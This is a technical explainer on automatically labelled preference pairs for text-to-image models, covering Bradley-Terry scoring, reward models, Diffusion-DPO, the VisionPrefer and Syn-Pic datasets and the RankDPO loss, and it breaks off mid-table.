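# Automatically labelled preference pairs for text-to-image models: methods, costs and label quality

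## What preference pairs are and how image generators learn from them

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first train it on large collections of captioned images, then often tune it on judgements of generated images. Each judgement is usually a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two images generated from it, and a label marking which image is better. The person or system that supplies the label is called the labeller. People labelled the first large datasets. Multimodal language models (language models that accept images as well as text), trained scoring models and fixed rules now supply many of the labels, at a small fraction of the cost.

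*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of images for a prompt that calls for two boats on a river. The left image is more attractive, but the right one matches the prompt better. A labeller giving an overall verdict has to weigh attractiveness against how well each image matches the prompt, and the label records only which image they chose.

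Fine-tuning on the pair should make the model more likely to generate images like the chosen one for similar prompts, and less likely to generate images like the rejected one.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generators that people tune this way are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Training one begins with spoiling a real image. A program draws random noise $\epsilon$ and blends it into the image $x$:

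$$x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The timestep $t$ sets the proportions of image and noise. At $t = 0$ the image is clean, and at the last step only noise remains. The network receives the blend $x_t$ and the prompt $c$, and predicts the added noise $\epsilon$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\|^2$ over many images and all noise levels.

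To make a new picture, the program runs this process backwards. It starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses fifty such steps for FLUX.2-dev, a recent model with 32 billion parameters. (FLUX.2 is a flow-matching model, so its network predicts a velocity instead of the noise, but it too learns from a squared error.) A picture's quality becomes visible only late in the run. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scored unfinished images along a forty-step run. All of them scored low up to step 15, and the good ones stood out clearly only from about step 30.

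The simplest way to make a pair is to generate two images from the same prompt with different starting noise. Dataset builders also use two different generators or vary the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences each generation step.

Preference pairs supply information about what people like, which the squared error does not measure. The squared error counts a dull photograph and a striking one equally if both have captions, and the captions on training images differ from the prompts that users type.

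### From two scores to a probability

To learn from choices, a training procedure needs to connect them to some number it can adjust. The standard connection is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every image $x$ has a score $r(c, x)$ for the prompt $c$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring image $x^w$ to image $x^l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

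$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and four points 98%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so the scale has no natural zero. Because both images in a pair are for the same prompt, the labels alone don't determine how scores for different prompts compare.

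The formula assumes that each image has a single score and that labellers differ only by chance. The boat example fits this assumption badly, because the labellers disagree about what to look for. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) treats each score as a bell curve with a mean and a spread, and averages the formula's probability over both images' curves. This reduces how much inconsistent labels distort the scores, but images are still ranked on a single scale.

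### Training a reward model and optimising against it

Pairs can improve a generator by two routes. The older one goes through a reward model, a model that gives a prompt and image a single score. Its loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the choice the labeller actually made:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l)\big)$$

The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected image higher and close to zero when it scores the chosen image much higher. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained their reward model, PickScore, with an equivalent loss that sets the target to 50:50 when the user declared a tie. Training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. The trained model can score images that no person has looked at.

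The second step is to tune the generator to raise those scores. Xu and colleagues do this directly with ReFL, which denoises an image up to a random point between steps 30 and 40, estimates the finished image from there, scores it, and passes the gradient of the score back into the generator. They also include the ordinary noise-prediction loss to stabilise training. Ban and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning. They generate 24 images per prompt, compare each image's reward with the group's average, and train the generator to make images like those above the average more likely and images like those below it less likely.

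This second option still works on strong current generators, although Ban and colleagues had to combine a preference score with checklist questions about the prompt and average two tuned versions of the model. In blind human comparisons on Arena, a public leaderboard, their method raised FLUX.2-dev from about 1,133 points to 1,202. Arena's points are rescaled Bradley-Terry scores, and under the usual Elo convention a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

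They also varied the number of human votes used to train the reward model. With 10,000 pairs, the tuned generator beat the untuned one in 53.7% of comparisons. Its win rate rose to 60.7% with 100,000 pairs, 61.1% with 500,000, and 64.2% with the full set of roughly 5.6 million. So 100,000 pairs produced about three quarters of the full set's gain over an even split. A multimodal language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged the comparisons, and each figure comes from one training run, so the small difference between 100,000 and 500,000 pairs may not be meaningful.

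### Direct Preference Optimization

The newer route drops the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, trains the generator on the pairs themselves. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, set out the steps for images. Let $p_\theta(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the generator in training assigns to image $x$ for prompt $c$, and let $p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)$ be the same probability under a frozen copy from before tuning, the reference model. DPO uses $\beta \log (p_\theta / p_{\text{ref}})$ as the score, with $\beta$ a constant, and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula:

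$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)$$

An image scores well here if tuning has made it more probable than it was before.

Diffusion models raise a difficulty, because nobody can feasibly compute the probability that one of them assigns to a given image. Wallace and colleagues got round this in 2024 by using denoising errors instead. The better a network recovers the noise from a spoiled copy of an image, the more readily it generates images like that one. For either image of the pair, define

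$$s(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c)\|^2$$

and the loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,s(x^w) - s(x^l)\,]\big)$$

averaged over pairs, timesteps and draws of noise. Term by term:

- $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c)\|^2$ is the error of the network in training on the noisy image.
- $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, c)\|^2$ is the reference model's error on the same noisy image. Subtracting it makes $s(x)$ a measure of change: negative if tuning has improved the denoising of this image, positive if tuning has made it worse.
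- $s(x^w) - s(x^l)$ compares that change across the pair. It is negative when the preferred image has gained relative to the rejected one.
- $\beta$ sets how much a given change counts. With a large $\beta$, a small departure from the reference model already brings the loss near zero, which keeps the tuned generator close to its starting point.

In each training step, the program takes a pair, picks a random timestep, and adds noise to both images. Both networks estimate the noise in each image, and the program adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss, which pushes the error down on the preferred image and up on the rejected one. At the start the two networks are identical, so both values of $s$ are zero, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Later, the error might be 0.01 below the reference model's on the preferred image and 0.01 above it on the rejected one. With an illustrative $\beta$ of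 100, the sigmoid would then be 0.88, the loss would be 0.13, and the pair's push on $\theta$ would be about a quarter of what it was at the start.

The loss depends only on the difference in denoising error between the two images, so it can fall even while the network gets worse at denoising both, as long as it gets worse faster on the rejected one.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, point out that the loss amounts to binary classification. The generator's errors imply a prediction of which image the labeller chose, and the loss takes the label as the correct answer. If the label is wrong, training moves the generator towards the worse image and away from the better one. The formula does not distinguish a careful annotator's labels from those of an unreliable program.

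DPO is practical because it trains on a stored file of pairs. It doesn't require generating images during training or passing gradients back through the generation process, which Karthik and colleagues consider a heavy burden of the reward-model route. They report that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had already tuned it with DPO on three million human preferences. But the generator learns only from the images in the file, so it matters which models made them and who chose between them.

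### The human datasets

Automatic labelling usually imitates or replaces one of three preference datasets from 2023. Their makers gathered the choices in quite different ways.

Xu and colleagues built ImageRewardDB with annotators from a professional data-labelling company. The prompts and images came from DiffusionDB, a public archive of users' prompts and the images generated from them. For each prompt, annotators rated four to nine images on match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them, and inspectors double-checked the work. The labelling took two months and produced 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. Even with training, two annotators chose the same image in only about 65% of pairs.

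For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 50 labellers and 7 checkers as contractors to build the dataset HPD v2. One of the paper's tables lists the annotators as experts, while the text describes average people without training in art. Before the labelling, ChatGPT rewrote the DiffusionDB prompts, 15% of which had named the artist Greg Rutkowski. The dataset contains 798,090 choices. For each of the 107,515 training prompts, one person ranked four images, and each ranking yields six pairs, which makes 645,090 choices. These are not independent judgements, since one odd placement in a ranking can affect three pairs. The other 153,000 choices come from a test set of 400 prompts with ten annotators each. The abstract also reports 433,760 pairs of images, which *FestDPO* (2026) repeats in rounded form, but the dataset's group sizes add up to exactly 433,760 single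 images.

Kirstain and colleagues collected labels from users of the Pick-a-Pic web application, who typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one and the user chose again, so one image can win several pairs in a row. Users had to sign in, and the researchers banned anyone who judged at an implausible speed. *FestDPO* reports that the second version of the dataset holds 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts, and Karthik and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost nearly $50,000. The design's strength is that users know what their own prompts were meant to produce, but its coverage of prompts is uneven. In the version that Wu and colleagues examined, prompts repeated more than fifty times made up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts but 34.9% of the examples.

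Larger human datasets have followed. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators score each of 918,315 pairs on looks, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality. Ma and colleagues' HPDv3, from August 2025, has 1.17 million comparisons. Some are choices that users of Midjourney, a commercial generator, made among four images for their own use. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each of the other pairs, and only pairs with an inter-annotator confidence above 95% went into training, which favours pairs with an obvious winner. Much of HPDv3's material comes from HPD v2, and so from old generators. *Linear-DPO* (2026) warns that such images may make stronger generators worse, and keeps only the 210,008 comparisons drawn from newer models and real images.

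*HPSv3++* (2026) builds a new dataset of about 212,000 human-labelled pairs from a single recent generator, Qwen-Image. People judged some pairs on how well the images followed the prompt and others on looks, and two automatic labellers then filtered these human preferences. The paper removed a pair only when both labellers picked the other image, but this still cut the prompt-following pairs from 145,000 to 95,000 and the pairs judged on looks from 164,000 to 117,000.

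The largest collection, used for Ban and colleagues' reward model, has around five million votes on more than 100 generators, cast on Arena between April 2025 and June 2026. They released only 1,000 of the training prompts, without the votes. A large number of votes can also cover relatively few pairs. *Finding the subjective truth*, by Rapidata, a company that sells crowd labelling, reports over two million votes. Because each comparison received 26 votes on each of three criteria, these cover only about 27,000 distinct pairs, all from 282 prompts.

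### Where automatic labels come from

An automatic label is one given without a person judging that pair. These labels have three main sources. A multimodal language model can compare the two images and pick the better one, as in some of Pham and colleagues' experiments. A reward model can score both images, and the image with the higher score is labelled as preferred. Karthik and colleagues combined the outputs of five reward models in this way to label new images for the Pick-a-Pic v2 prompts. The label can also come from a fixed rule, such as whether an object detector finds the requested number of objects or a text reader recovers the words that the prompt asked for.

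## Labelling by multimodal language models

The most direct way to get a label from a multimodal language model is to show it the images, give it the written criteria that an annotator would use, and record its answer. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Multimodal Large Language Models Make Text-to-Image Generative Models Align Better*, using OpenAI's GPT-4 Vision to rate about 716,000 generated images over roughly 15 days. Their dataset, VisionPrefer, is an early example, and much stronger labelling models and image generators now exist. It is still worth examining in detail because the researchers, most of them at Microsoft Research Asia, published their instructions to the model and tested several of their design choices.

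### The VisionPrefer pipeline

The prompts came from DiffusionDB, whose users often padded a description with the names of artists, websites and rendering software. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that 28.5% of the prompts contained the word "artstation", the name of a website for digital artists. These style words often contradict each other, and when they do, nobody can judge whether an image fits the prompt.

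GPT-4 therefore rewrote the prompts as single sentences, leaving out artists, websites, lighting and image quality. A prompt for a gorilla skull that named an artist, a visual-effects company and ArtStation became "Neon gorilla skull in a cyberpunk style." The rewriting sometimes removed content as well. One prompt placed a man with a lynx's head on a bed aboard the Nostromo, the spaceship from *Alien*, and the rewrite kept the bed but not the ship. The researchers used a detector to filter out unsafe prompts and kept both the originals and the rewrites, 179,000 prompts in all, so many of the style words remain in the dataset.

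They then generated four images per prompt with models drawn at random from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and Stable Diffusion XL. Each model supplied about a quarter of the images. They also drew the guidance scale at random between 3 and 12. At each step of generation, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference by the guidance scale $w$:

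$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big)$$

At $w = 1$ this is the ordinary estimate for the prompt. At $w = 9$ the program moves nine times as far in the direction the prompt indicates. Low values give varied images that may ignore parts of the prompt. Higher values give images that follow it more closely, though very high values tend to produce harsh colours. Varying the scale therefore gives the labeller images that differ in quality even when they come from the same generator. For Stable Diffusion XL, GPT-4 Vision usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to those at 3, which matches what Kirstain and colleagues found among human users.

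For the labels, the researchers sent GPT-4 Vision all four images in one request and asked about a single aspect at a time. It gave each image a whole number from 1 to 5 and a short written reason. The four aspects were:

- Prompt-following, from no match at all to meeting every requirement.
- Aesthetics, from a blurred, chaotic picture to one with perfect exposure, rich colours and masterful composition.
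- Fidelity, meaning that things have the shape they should have. The instructions gave examples of mistakes, such as a unicorn with several horns or a hand without exactly five fingers.
- Harmlessness, from explicit sexual content or real violence to an image suitable for everyone.

The model had instructions to rate each image independently. The instructions for three of the aspects also included a statement that the order of the images has nothing to do with the rating, but those for prompt-following did not.

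These aspects overlap. The top fidelity rating requires an image to be "beautiful and coordinated" as well as free of errors, so beauty affects both the fidelity and aesthetic ratings. In the paper's sample annotations, GPT-4 Vision also took a fidelity point off a picture of a building because it lacked the warm summer light that the prompt implied, which is a prompt-following problem. The aesthetic scale links dull colours to a rating of 3 and vibrant ones to a 4, which puts deliberately muted pictures at a disadvantage.

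The output format put the rating before the reason. Because a language model writes its answer in order, the reason could not influence the rating and may not show how the model arrived at it. Wu, Huang and colleagues also used the reasons to edit images. They took 200 images with ratings below 3, had GPT-4 turn the reasons into editing instructions, and passed these to an image editor. One image was supposed to show the Mona Lisa eating a burrito but didn't, so the instruction was to make her eat one. Ten participants preferred the edited images to the originals more than half the time.

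### From ratings to pairs

To turn the ratings into preference pairs, the researchers averaged the four aspects for each image and ranked the images by their averages. Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door", and the labeller gives these invented ratings:

| Image | Prompt-following | Aesthetics | Fidelity | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything correct, flat lighting | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
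| B: beautiful light, but a green door | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| C: bicycle stands beside the door | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.50 |
| D: no door, and a bent wheel | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.50 |

Four images make six pairs. C beats A, B and D, and A and B both beat D. A and B tie, so the ratings yield five labels.

C beats A by a quarter of a point and D by a full point, but both results become the same kind of label, and DPO gives them equal weight. Raising A's fidelity rating by one point, to 5, would have changed two of the six pairs, because A would have tied with C and beaten B. The pairs also depend on which criteria are used, since A would have beaten C on prompt-following alone and harmlessness alone would have produced no pairs.

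A and B tie for the same reason that the two boats were difficult. One image matches the prompt better and the other looks better. Wu, Huang and colleagues' training loss requires a better and a worse image, so it cannot use tied pairs. The simplest solution is to drop them. The loss that Kirstain and colleagues used for PickScore can include them, with a target of 50:50. Breaking ties at random is worse than dropping or including them, because DPO would then train the generator towards an arbitrarily chosen image.

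Whole-number ratings make ties likely, because the average of four ratings from 1 to 5 can take only 17 values. GPT-4 Vision gave most images a 5 for fidelity and harmlessness, and when both ratings are 5, the average can take only nine values. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that models that answer in words are typically limited to binary judgements or coarse scales, whereas an ordinary reward model produces a continuous score.

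Averaging also lets a high rating on one aspect make up for a low rating on any other, including safety. An explicit image rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 (safety last) averages 4.0 and beats a harmless but clumsy one rated 3, 4, 3 and 5, which averages 3.75. In one of the paper's own sample annotations, for a prompt about minimalist summer architecture, two images tie at 4.25 although one lost two points for implied nudity. GPT-4 Vision rated that image, of a figure at a window, 5, 4, 5 and 3, and the other, of a plain façade, 4, 4, 4 and 5.

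There are other ways to combine the aspects. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes human annotation with a strict order of priority: match to the prompt first, then structural distortion, then texture, then beauty. Under a rule like that, A would win all three of its comparisons in the bicycle example. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) avoids combining them at all. It records a win, loss or tie on each dimension and gives the generator the whole list during training. A against B would then count as a win on prompt-following, a loss on aesthetics and two ties. (The paper takes its dimensions from the original human label and four scoring models, but the method would work equally well with ratings from a multimodal language model.)

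A developer can also discard images with middling scores. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes generating six images per prompt, discarding those with a score of 3, and pairing those with a 4 or 5 against those with a 1 or 2. The two images in a pair therefore differ by at least two points, but some prompts yield no pairs, for instance when all six images score 4 or 5.

*OSPO* (2025) shows what happens without such a filter. It examines 16,000 preference samples that Janus-Pro-7B, a model that can both read and generate images, produced for itself by labelling the best and worst of several attempts. In every category of prompt, many pairs contained two images that followed the prompt equally well. In some of these pairs, both images got every element right or both got every element wrong, yet one was still labelled "preferred".

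The exact size of VisionPrefer is unclear. With six pairs per prompt, its 179,000 prompts can give at most 1.07 million pairs if ratings are averaged across aspects, or 4.3 million if each aspect counts separately. The paper reports 1.2 million choices, which matches neither figure exactly. It also describes the dataset as 179,000 pairs of images, which must mean 179,000 sets of four.

### Tests of the design

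Wu, Huang and colleagues tested whether to ask GPT-4 Vision for ratings or for direct comparisons. They used both methods to label 1,000 samples from ImageRewardDB and 500 from HPD, a human preference dataset. For direct comparisons, the model named the better of two images on a given aspect or declared them equal. Labels derived from ratings matched the human choices more often on both datasets.

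The Qwen-Image developers made a similar comparison in 2026 with human labels. They trained one reward model on individual scores and another on pairwise choices, and used each to tune an image generator. The generator tuned with the score-trained model produced finer texture and fewer artifacts, and they adopted scoring throughout. This fits the earlier result, but it concerns how to train a reward model and is little evidence of how best to question a language model.

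They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's answers are. At higher temperatures, GPT-4 Vision's answers matched people's less often and were less consistent when it saw the same images again. Low temperatures are therefore better for labelling, but consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, since a model at temperature zero may repeat the same mistake.

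To compare labellers, the researchers repeated the whole collection with two other models, Google's Gemini Pro Vision and the open model LLaVA 1.6-34B, collecting about as many labels from each. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on human choices. GPT-4 Vision's labels gave the most accurate reward model, followed by Gemini's. GPT-4 Vision's own labels had also matched people's most often, at or near 70%, on pairs that people had judged. A quick check against a small human dataset was therefore enough to identify the best labeller for a large dataset, at least among these three.

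The researchers also trained a reward model, VP-Score, on VisionPrefer's ratings, averaged over the four aspects. It has the same architecture as ImageReward, Xu and colleagues' reward model, so the two differ mainly in their training data. On three human test sets, VP-Score averaged 70.5% accuracy, compared with 66.3% for ImageReward and 71.3% for HPS v2, the reward model trained on HPD v2. Versions of VP-Score trained on a single aspect were all less accurate than the one trained on the average.

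The researchers then left out one aspect at a time, used the resulting reward model to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, and had people judge the images on the missing aspect. The win rate fell from 58.07% to 56.70% without the prompt-following ratings, from 55.96% to 53.82% without aesthetics, and from 52.20% to 50.51% without fidelity. All three changes are in the expected direction, but they are small. The published win counts imply about 440 to 540 comparisons for each win rate, and with so few, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about two points.

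Leaving out harmlessness had a much clearer effect. The researchers generated 1,000 images from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content and ran a standard detector over them. The detector flagged 4.4% of the images when the reward model was trained on ratings of all four aspects, and 20.2% when the harmlessness ratings were left out. The gap is too large to be chance, although it depends on how one detector classifies unsafe images.

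Generators tuned with HPS v2 and PickScore, both trained on human choices, had rates of 21.1% and 22.3%. These are close to VP-Score's rate without the harmlessness ratings, so the improvement seems to come from those ratings and not from using a model to label. Human annotators can also rate harmlessness, as Xu and colleagues' annotators did.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

The most important test compares generators tuned on VisionPrefer with those tuned on human labels. Wu, Huang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four datasets with D3PO, a version of DPO that treats each denoising step as a separate decision. They generated 64 images per test prompt, used reward models to select the best three, and asked ten people to rank them. The table gives the win rates, in percent, on prompts from three sources.

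| Training data | DiffusionDB | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionPrefer (GPT-4 Vision) | 59.03 | 59.17 | 59.44 |
| Pick-a-Pic (human) | 59.43 | 58.33 | 58.23 |
| HPD (human) | 57.08 | 55.71 | 54.49 |
| ImageRewardDB (human) | 54.31 | 53.87 | 55.01 |

The win rates appear to be measured against the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, as they are in the paper's matching table for reward models. All four datasets score above 50%, which would be impossible if the tuned generators had been compared only with each other. So the generators tuned on VisionPrefer and Pick-a-Pic both beat the same starting model by about the same amount, and 59.03% is not VisionPrefer's win rate against Pick-a-Pic.

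The published win counts add up to 736 for VisionPrefer and 730 for Pick-a-Pic, each out of about 1,240 comparisons. This difference of half a percentage point could easily be due to chance. VisionPrefer's lead of nearly five points over ImageRewardDB is more likely to be real.

The researchers also report that the VisionPrefer generator won or tied more than half of its direct comparisons with each rival trained on human data. This is a weak test, because a generator with 35% wins, 20% ties and 45% losses would pass it.

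These results show that tuning a generator on a dataset labelled by GPT-4 Vision can work about as well as tuning it on Pick-a-Pic. They don't show that GPT-4 Vision's labels are as good as human ones, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and, to a lesser extent, their images. VisionPrefer has about three times as many prompts as Pick-a-Pic v2. Its prompts come from DiffusionDB, as do many of the test prompts, whereas Pick-a-Pic's come from its users. *FestDPO* lists Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and Stable Diffusion XL variants as the sources of Pick-a-Pic v2's images, and VisionPrefer used all of these and added only Stable Diffusion 1.5. A cleaner experiment would have GPT-4 Vision relabel Pick-a-Pic's pairs, then compare copies of the same generator tuned on each set of labels.

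Using a reward model to select three images out of 64 also affects the result, because people judged each generator at its best. Someone who generates a single image may see a different gap. The later study is at least broader than the paper's earlier version, which used the same selection with only three annotators and one set of prompts.

Tuning with a reward model gave equally close results. Wu, Huang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ReFL, using VP-Score and five other scoring models in turn. VP-Score's win rates on the three prompt sets were 57.98%, 57.09% and 57.80%, compared with 58.21%, 56.87% and 57.89% for HPS v2.

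### Newer models in narrower roles

*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* observes that text-to-image reward models are still usually trained on pairs labelled by humans. But since 2025, researchers have used newer multimodal models at many stages of creating preference data, often with more specific questions than those used for VisionPrefer.

*FocusDPO* (2025) deals with generators that must reproduce particular subjects, such as a given dog or handbag, from reference pictures. GPT-4o answers ten yes-or-no questions about whether the subject in an image matches its reference, and the score is the number of yes answers. Human experts also score each image out of ten. An image counts as a positive example only if both scores are at least 9, and as a negative one only if both are at most 6. This removes borderline cases but saves no human labour, because a person still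 has to score every image.

This kind of checklist suits image editing because the instruction specifies what should change. In *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (2026), a multimodal model receives the original image, the edited image, the instruction, a list of points to check, and the answers and reasoning of several other models. It then gives its own yes-or-no verdict on each point, and a second model uses these verdicts to find which of the other models was most accurate. This comparison treats the verdicts as correct, so an error that the first model shares with the others can go unnoticed.

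Some generators label their own images. *OSPO* has a model break each prompt into small questions, generate candidate images, and answer the questions about those images (visual question answering). The method scores each image from the answers, then uses the scores to remove unclear pairs and select a single pair for training. This method needs no outside labeller, but the model may be bad at judging the same things it is bad at drawing, such as the number of cups in a picture. Pham and colleagues also test self-labelling for diffusion models, using the preference implied by the generator's own denoising errors.

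For the *InstructEngine* dataset (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote pairs of contrasting prompts, Stable Diffusion XL generated the images, and GPT-4o then removed those that did not match their prompt, leaving about 25,000 samples. It was known from the start which image suited which prompt, so GPT-4o never had to choose the better of two images. Lu and colleagues chose this design to avoid the cost of human annotation and of reward models, whose accuracy they also doubted, and to use differences between prompts as well as between images.

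*PreferThinker* (2025), which concerns individual users' tastes, also uses a model to explain labels rather than decide them. Claude 3.7 receives the user's likes and dislikes together with the correct answer, and writes matching scores and an explanation. Another model then learns from these explanations. Because Claude is given the answer, its explanations always reach the correct conclusion, so their accuracy doesn't measure how often Claude would pick the right image unaided.

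The size of these datasets depends on their purpose. *Pico-Banana-400K* (2025), an image-editing dataset with about 400,000 examples, as its name indicates, uses one Gemini model to write the editing instructions and a stronger one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to verify the results. *DyCoRM* (2026) is much smaller, with 5,068 prompts and five to seven image pairs for each. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, and Gemini 3 Flash removed the contradictory or ambiguous ones. The images come from 14 generators, including GPT-Image-1, Seedream 4.0 and Qwen-Image, compared with four for VisionPrefer. They are therefore closer to what current generators produce, and the mistakes a labeller has to find are likely to be subtler than a missing object such as a door.

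## Labelling by trained reward models

Reward models label a pair by scoring both images. Most have learned their standards from people's past choices, whereas GPT-4 Vision worked from written criteria. Reward models also run quickly. Karthik and colleagues used five scoring models to label 232,000 images, and each model needed only a few hours on one graphics processor.

Reward models still depend on human choices, but people make them before the model is trained. ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 all learned from human preference datasets from 2023, and they can label any number of new pairs without further human labelling.

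Labelling also has to be repeated as generators improve, because a reward model trained on old images may judge new ones badly. *HPSv3++*, for instance, combines a new annotated dataset of a frontier generator's images with a training method that takes the generator's capability into account. Together, these raised accuracy on GenAI-Bench, a test of human preferences, to 76.3%, a reported gain of 5.5% over HPSv3. Some developers still have people do the labelling directly. For the DPO pairs in *LongCat-Image Technical Report*, an annotation team scored every image.

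### The Syn-Pic pipeline

Karthik and colleagues, from Snap and several German research institutions, first posted their dataset Syn-Pic in 2024 and published the work at the ICCV conference in 2025. They built it as follows:

1. They took the 58,000 prompts of Pick-a-Pic v2 and left out its images and human labels.
2. They generated one image per prompt with each of four models: Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade.
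3. They scored every image with five models: HPS v2.1, MPS, PickScore, ImageReward and VQAScore.
4. For each scorer, they compared each image with the other three for the same prompt and counted its wins.
5. They added up the wins across scorers and divided by the number of comparisons.

The result for image $x^i$ is its win share:

$$\phi_i = \frac{C_i}{n(k-1)}$$

Here $C_i$ is the number of wins, $n$ the number of scorers and $k$ the number of images. With five scorers and four images, each image takes part in 15 comparisons. An image that wins 12 of them has a win share of 0.8. Sorting each prompt's images by win share produces a ranking, which yields up to six preference pairs.

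Karthik and colleagues call the dataset fully synthetic, and no person judged any of its images. But four of the five scorers were trained on human preferences. (HPS v2.1 is a later version of HPS v2, and MPS was trained on Zhang and colleagues' dataset.) The fifth, VQAScore, is the probability that a visual question answering model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes, so it measures only how well the image matches the prompt.

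### Combining scorers that disagree

Suppose the prompt is "three red kites over a beach". Image A shows three kites and looks good. B is beautiful but has only two kites. C has all three but is blurred, and D has one kite and looks fairly good. One scorer mostly measures how well an image matches the prompt, and the other mostly measures how good it looks. The scores below are invented.

| Image | Prompt scorer | Looks scorer | Wins, prompt scorer | Wins, looks scorer | Win share |
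|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 22 | 3 | 2 | 5/6 |
| B | 0.3 | 24 | 1 | 3 | 4/6 |
| C | 0.9 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 2/6 |
| D | −0.8 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |

The final ranking is A, B, C, D, which differs from each scorer's own ranking. Counting wins also keeps differences in scale between the scorers from affecting the result. The looks scorer's values are spread more widely, so averaging the raw scores would give B, A, D, C, the same ranking as the looks scorer alone.

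The two scorers agree on only three of the six pairs: A over C, A over D and B over D. They disagree on A against B, and A has more total wins than B only because of its results against the other images. Without C, A and B would tie at three wins each. The choice of generators can therefore change a pair's label even if its two images stay the same.

*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead averages each image's rank across scorers. This gives the same order as the win share, because an image that a scorer ranks first of four wins three comparisons, one ranked second wins two, and so on.

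Both methods ignore how large a lead is. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps that information by replacing each win or loss with a Bradley-Terry probability, $\sigma(R_i - R_j)$, where $R$ is the scorer's value. A narrow win then counts as slightly more than 0.5. However, Yuan and colleagues point out that this method doesn't correct for differences in spread between scorers. In the kite example, B averages 0.70 and A averages 0.68, so B moves into first place, largely because the looks scorer has wider gaps between its scores.

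A stricter option is to discard pairs where the criteria conflict. *VisionReward* (2024), which scores images on many dimensions, trains on a pair only if one image dominates the other across them. With the two kite scorers as the dimensions, this rule would keep only the three undisputed pairs.

### The RankDPO loss

Ordinary DPO would give the six kite pairs equal weight, although the ranking contains more information than that. Karthik and colleagues' RankDPO uses the same measure $s(x)$ as DPO, the change in denoising error relative to the reference model, but multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

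$$L_{\text{RankDPO}} = -\sum_{i \text{ ranked above } j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log \sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,s(x^i) - s(x^j)\,]\big)$$

averaged over prompts, timesteps and draws of noise. The weight is

$$\Delta_{ij} = (G_i - G_j)\,(d_i - d_j), \qquad G_i = 2^{\phi_i} - 1, \qquad d_i = \frac{1}{\log(1 + \tau_i)}$$

where $\tau_i$ is the image's rank, with 1 the best. $G$ is called the gain and $d$ the discount. Both come from research on search engines, where a mistake near the top of the results matters more than one further down. These are the weights for the kite images, using logarithms to base 2 (another base would rescale them all equally):

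| Pair | Ranks | Scorers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over D | 1 and 4 | agree | 0.375 |
| A over C | 1 and 3 | agree | 0.261 |
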